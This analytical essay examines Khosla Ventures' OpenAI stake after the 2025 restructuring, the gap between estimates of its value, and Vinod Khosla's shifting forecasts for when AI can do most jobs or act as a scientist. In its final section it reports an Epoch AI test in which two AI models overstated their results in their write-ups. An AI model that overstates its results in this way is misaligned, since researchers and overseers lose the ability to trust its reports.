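OpenAI's newer investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. The profit cap may already have been loosening. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years, though OpenAI never acknowledged that change.

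On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the restructuring was complete. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to returns above the investors' caps in exchange for 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

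According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same type of stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and the remaining 47% went to other investors and current and former employees. Khosla Ventures' shares are part of that 47%. The Information had named the firm among the investors with capped returns who would gain a "theoretically limitless upside".

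Any return above $5 billion on Khosla Ventures' first $50 million will be due to a deal made in 2025, when OpenAI needed to satisfy much larger investors.

### $43 billion or $1.5 billion?

At a valuation of $852 billion, 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion. An ownership table that began circulating around the start of April 2026 gives a far lower figure. The VC Corner's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Just Leaked* (2026) quoted the table's label, "estimated/reconstructed — not an official disclosure". The *Cap Table Mess* page, which presents itself as an account of the leaked table, puts Khosla Ventures' return at 30 times its $50 million investment, or $1.5 billion, which is less than 0.2 per cent of OpenAI at that valuation.

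Dilution explains part of the gap. Microsoft held 32.5% before OpenAI's recent funding rounds and 27% after them, according to Capital Brief, so those rounds cost it about a sixth of its share. The March 2026 round then gave new money 14% of the company. Microsoft's own 32.5% must also have reduced other people's shares. If all these reductions fell on Khosla Ventures in proportion, its stake shrank as follows:

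5% × 0.675 × 0.83 × 0.86 ≈ 2.4%

That would have been worth about $20 billion in March 2026. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI also issued shares to employees.

The cap could explain more. If OpenAI converted the old claim into shares worth exactly the claim's $5 billion maximum in October 2025, those shares would have been 1% of the company. They would have risen to $7.3 billion by March 2026, when OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before that month's investment.

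| Assumption | Share of OpenAI, March 2026 | Value | Multiple of $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dilution, no cap | 5% | $43 billion | 852 |
| Dilution by later investors, no cap | 2.4% | $20 billion | about 410 |
| Conversion at the $5 billion ceiling | 0.86% | $7.3 billion | 146 |
| Reconstructed table | 0.18% | $1.5 billion | 30 |

The $1.5 billion figure would be right if Khosla Ventures had accepted shares worth only about $1 billion in the conversion, or had sold most of its stake. Either is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the figure is out of date. The *Cap Table Mess* page gives the same 30-times return for April 2023, when 5% of $29 billion was about $1.5 billion. OpenAI's value then rose 29-fold, but the return on the page didn't change.

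The page also conflicts with Brockman's sworn testimony in May 2026 that employees held about 25% of the shares, as reported in *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. Adding that to the page's figures for the Foundation, Microsoft and six other large investors gives 102%, which leaves nothing for Khosla Ventures.

Khosla's stake therefore seems more likely to have been worth between $7 billion and $20 billion in March 2026 than $1.5 billion or $43 billion. It would be worth about 45% more at the November valuation. Even this wide range is a guess, because nobody appears to have published the stake's conversion terms, how many shares his firm received or whether it has sold any.

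### Later money, and money not yet received

Khosla Ventures invested in OpenAI again in October 2024, through a separate $405 million vehicle that pooled its own money with that of outside investors, according to ChainCatcher's *Khosla Ventures raises over $400 million* (2024). The investment was eight times the size of the first, and OpenAI's valuation was 157 times as high. After dilution in OpenAI's next two big rounds, the vehicle's holding would have been worth about $1.6 billion by March 2026, slightly more than the 2019 stake's value in the reconstructed table.

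The second purchase is not evidence of early foresight, because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT by then. Khosla defended the price on ordinary commercial grounds, telling Bergman that many listed companies had higher prices relative to revenue and "much lower growth". OpenAI did not name his firm among the investors in its March 2026 round, but it named the University of California, one of his limited partners, which was now buying directly.

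These gains remain on paper until Khosla Ventures sells its shares or distributes them to its limited partners. When Thrive Capital began selling part of its OpenAI stake, The Next Web wrote that "a mark is not money until someone else pays for it." OpenAI's planned stock market listing in 2027 would make selling much easier.

Paper returns can still help a firm raise money. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Khosla Ventures was seeking up to $5.5 billion, its largest raise in two decades, after raising around $4 billion a year earlier. The article linked the record funds at several firms to their paper gains on OpenAI and Anthropic.

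### From 2048 to 2030

About two weeks after GPT-4 came out, Khosla told Albergotti that AI would be able to do 80% of all jobs in 25 years, which put the date at 2048. In the same interview, he said his 2012 forecast for doctors and teachers would come true "a lot faster" than that. So GPT-4 had made him more optimistic about AI in those professions.

His 2048 forecast for jobs was later than the 2024 to 2034 range he had given CNN in 2014 for machine judgement to surpass human judgement almost everywhere, perhaps because jobs include physical work. Even so, it was hardly ahead of expert opinion. In a survey that autumn, AI researchers gave even odds of reaching a more demanding milestone by 2047.

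The 2048 date was 29 years after the 2019 deal, too long a wait for an investor who required a 20% annual return. If Khosla had held a similar view in 2018, he must have expected OpenAI to pay off well before AI could do most jobs.

His later statements give these dates:

| Said in | What would happen | His timing | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI can do 80% of jobs | 25 years | 2048 |
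| May 2024 | Expertise is nearly free | 2035–2049 | 2035–2049 |
| August 2024 | People no longer need to work | 30, 40 or 50 years | 2054–2074 |
| September 2024 | AI takes over job functions by itself | 10–25 years | 2034–2049 |
| October 2024 | AI replaces 80% of the work in 80% of jobs | 25 years | 2049 |
| Mid-2025 | AI can do 80% of jobs | Five years | 2030 |
| Mid-2025 | People no longer need to work | By 2040 | 2040 |
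| March 2026 | AI can do 80% of jobs | From about 2030 | 2030 |

Khosla's statements from 2024 are fairly consistent with one another. The May dates are from a slide deck, *Plausible tomorrows* (Khosla, 2024). In August he told Rajvanshi that for the next decade every professional would have an "AI intern" working under human supervision. In his September essay, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, he expected AI to take over whole job functions after that decade, 10 to 25 years out. He also noted that societies might not allow AI to do every job it could do, and that adoption could lag even if the technology advanced quickly.

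By the middle of 2025 his dates had moved sharply. "Within the next five years", he said, AI would be able to do 80% of any economically valuable job, as quoted by Lutz (2025), in *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs*. The headline turned a forecast about what AI could do into one about what it would replace. Khosla kept the date in 2026, telling Fortune that 80% of jobs would be "capable of being done by an AI" from about 2030, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%...*

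Some of the apparent shift in Khosla's forecasts comes from comparing forecasts about replacement with forecasts about capability. But he described capability in almost the same words in March 2023 and March 2026, and moved the date from 2048 to 2030. He also moved up his date for the end of the need to work by at least 14 years in under a year. He gave no reason for either change in these interviews.

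Khosla's 80% figure is also ambiguous. In his September 2024 essay he wrote that AI could do "80% of 80% of all jobs", which is 64% of the work if every job counts equally. In March 2026 he said "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs", which makes sense only if he still had the 64% in mind. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2030 will have to decide whether he meant 80% or 64%.

Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts today’s 5-year-olds won’t ever need...*, set Khosla's views beside a survey in which executives reported little effect from AI so far. Khosla could accept that finding without changing the date of his forecast, because that date hasn't arrived and early evidence about adoption can't settle a claim about capability.

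Khosla has assessed some of his older predictions, The American Bazaar reported. He had predicted that more than a billion people would program in ordinary language, and conceded that "we aren't there yet", citing 40 million users of the coding service Replit. He was more generous about his prediction that machines would replace about 80% of what doctors do, citing studies in which AI outperformed doctors. Those studies support his view of what AI can do, but they don't show that it has replaced anyone's work.

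### Is AGI already here?

In April 2025 Khosla Ventures published a podcast episode that it described as covering Khosla's "belief that AGI is already here" (Khosla and Agarwal 2025, *Why I Backed OpenAI, AGI, & the Zero to One Team*). If he was right, AGI arrived within the range he gave CNN, about six years after the OpenAI deal.

But the description doesn't define AGI, and a few months later he said that AI would need up to five more years to do 80% of jobs. Physical jobs could account for some of that wait, but his examples of jobs still to come included accountants, radiologists and chip designers, whose work is largely intellectual. He was probably using a less demanding definition of AGI than the ability to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. His belief that AGI had arrived therefore can't confirm his 2014 forecast.

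### AI scientists by the end of 2027

In one of his shorter-term forecasts, Khosla told Joaquin in December 2024 that AI scientists would be the technology's most significant result and would "emerge within 2 to 3 years", or between December 2026 and December 2027. He expected them to speed up discovery in fields such as biology and materials science, and to add the equivalent of tens of millions of scientists within five years. He didn't say what an AI system would have to do to count as a scientist.

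The strongest evidence in his favour comes from mathematics, where AI has produced results of an importance that few human scientists ever match. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. A day later, OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), called the two big open problems in optimization.

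There is also evidence from biology. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins, some of which showed signs of binding to their targets in laboratory tests. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

AI has done worse at research in which it must find its own approach and judge the results. The research group Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and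 still didn't fully solve the task.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) found a similar weakness. AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

The difference may be how easily the work can be checked. A famous conjecture is stated precisely, and software can verify many proofs line by line. The inventor of a new training method has to find it by trial and error and notice when an experiment has failed.

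Khosla's forecast came true at the early end of his range if an AI scientist only has to make major discoveries on problems people set for it. But if it must also choose promising ideas, test them and report its results honestly, the published tests suggest that the forecast hasn't come true yet. His range runs until December 2027.
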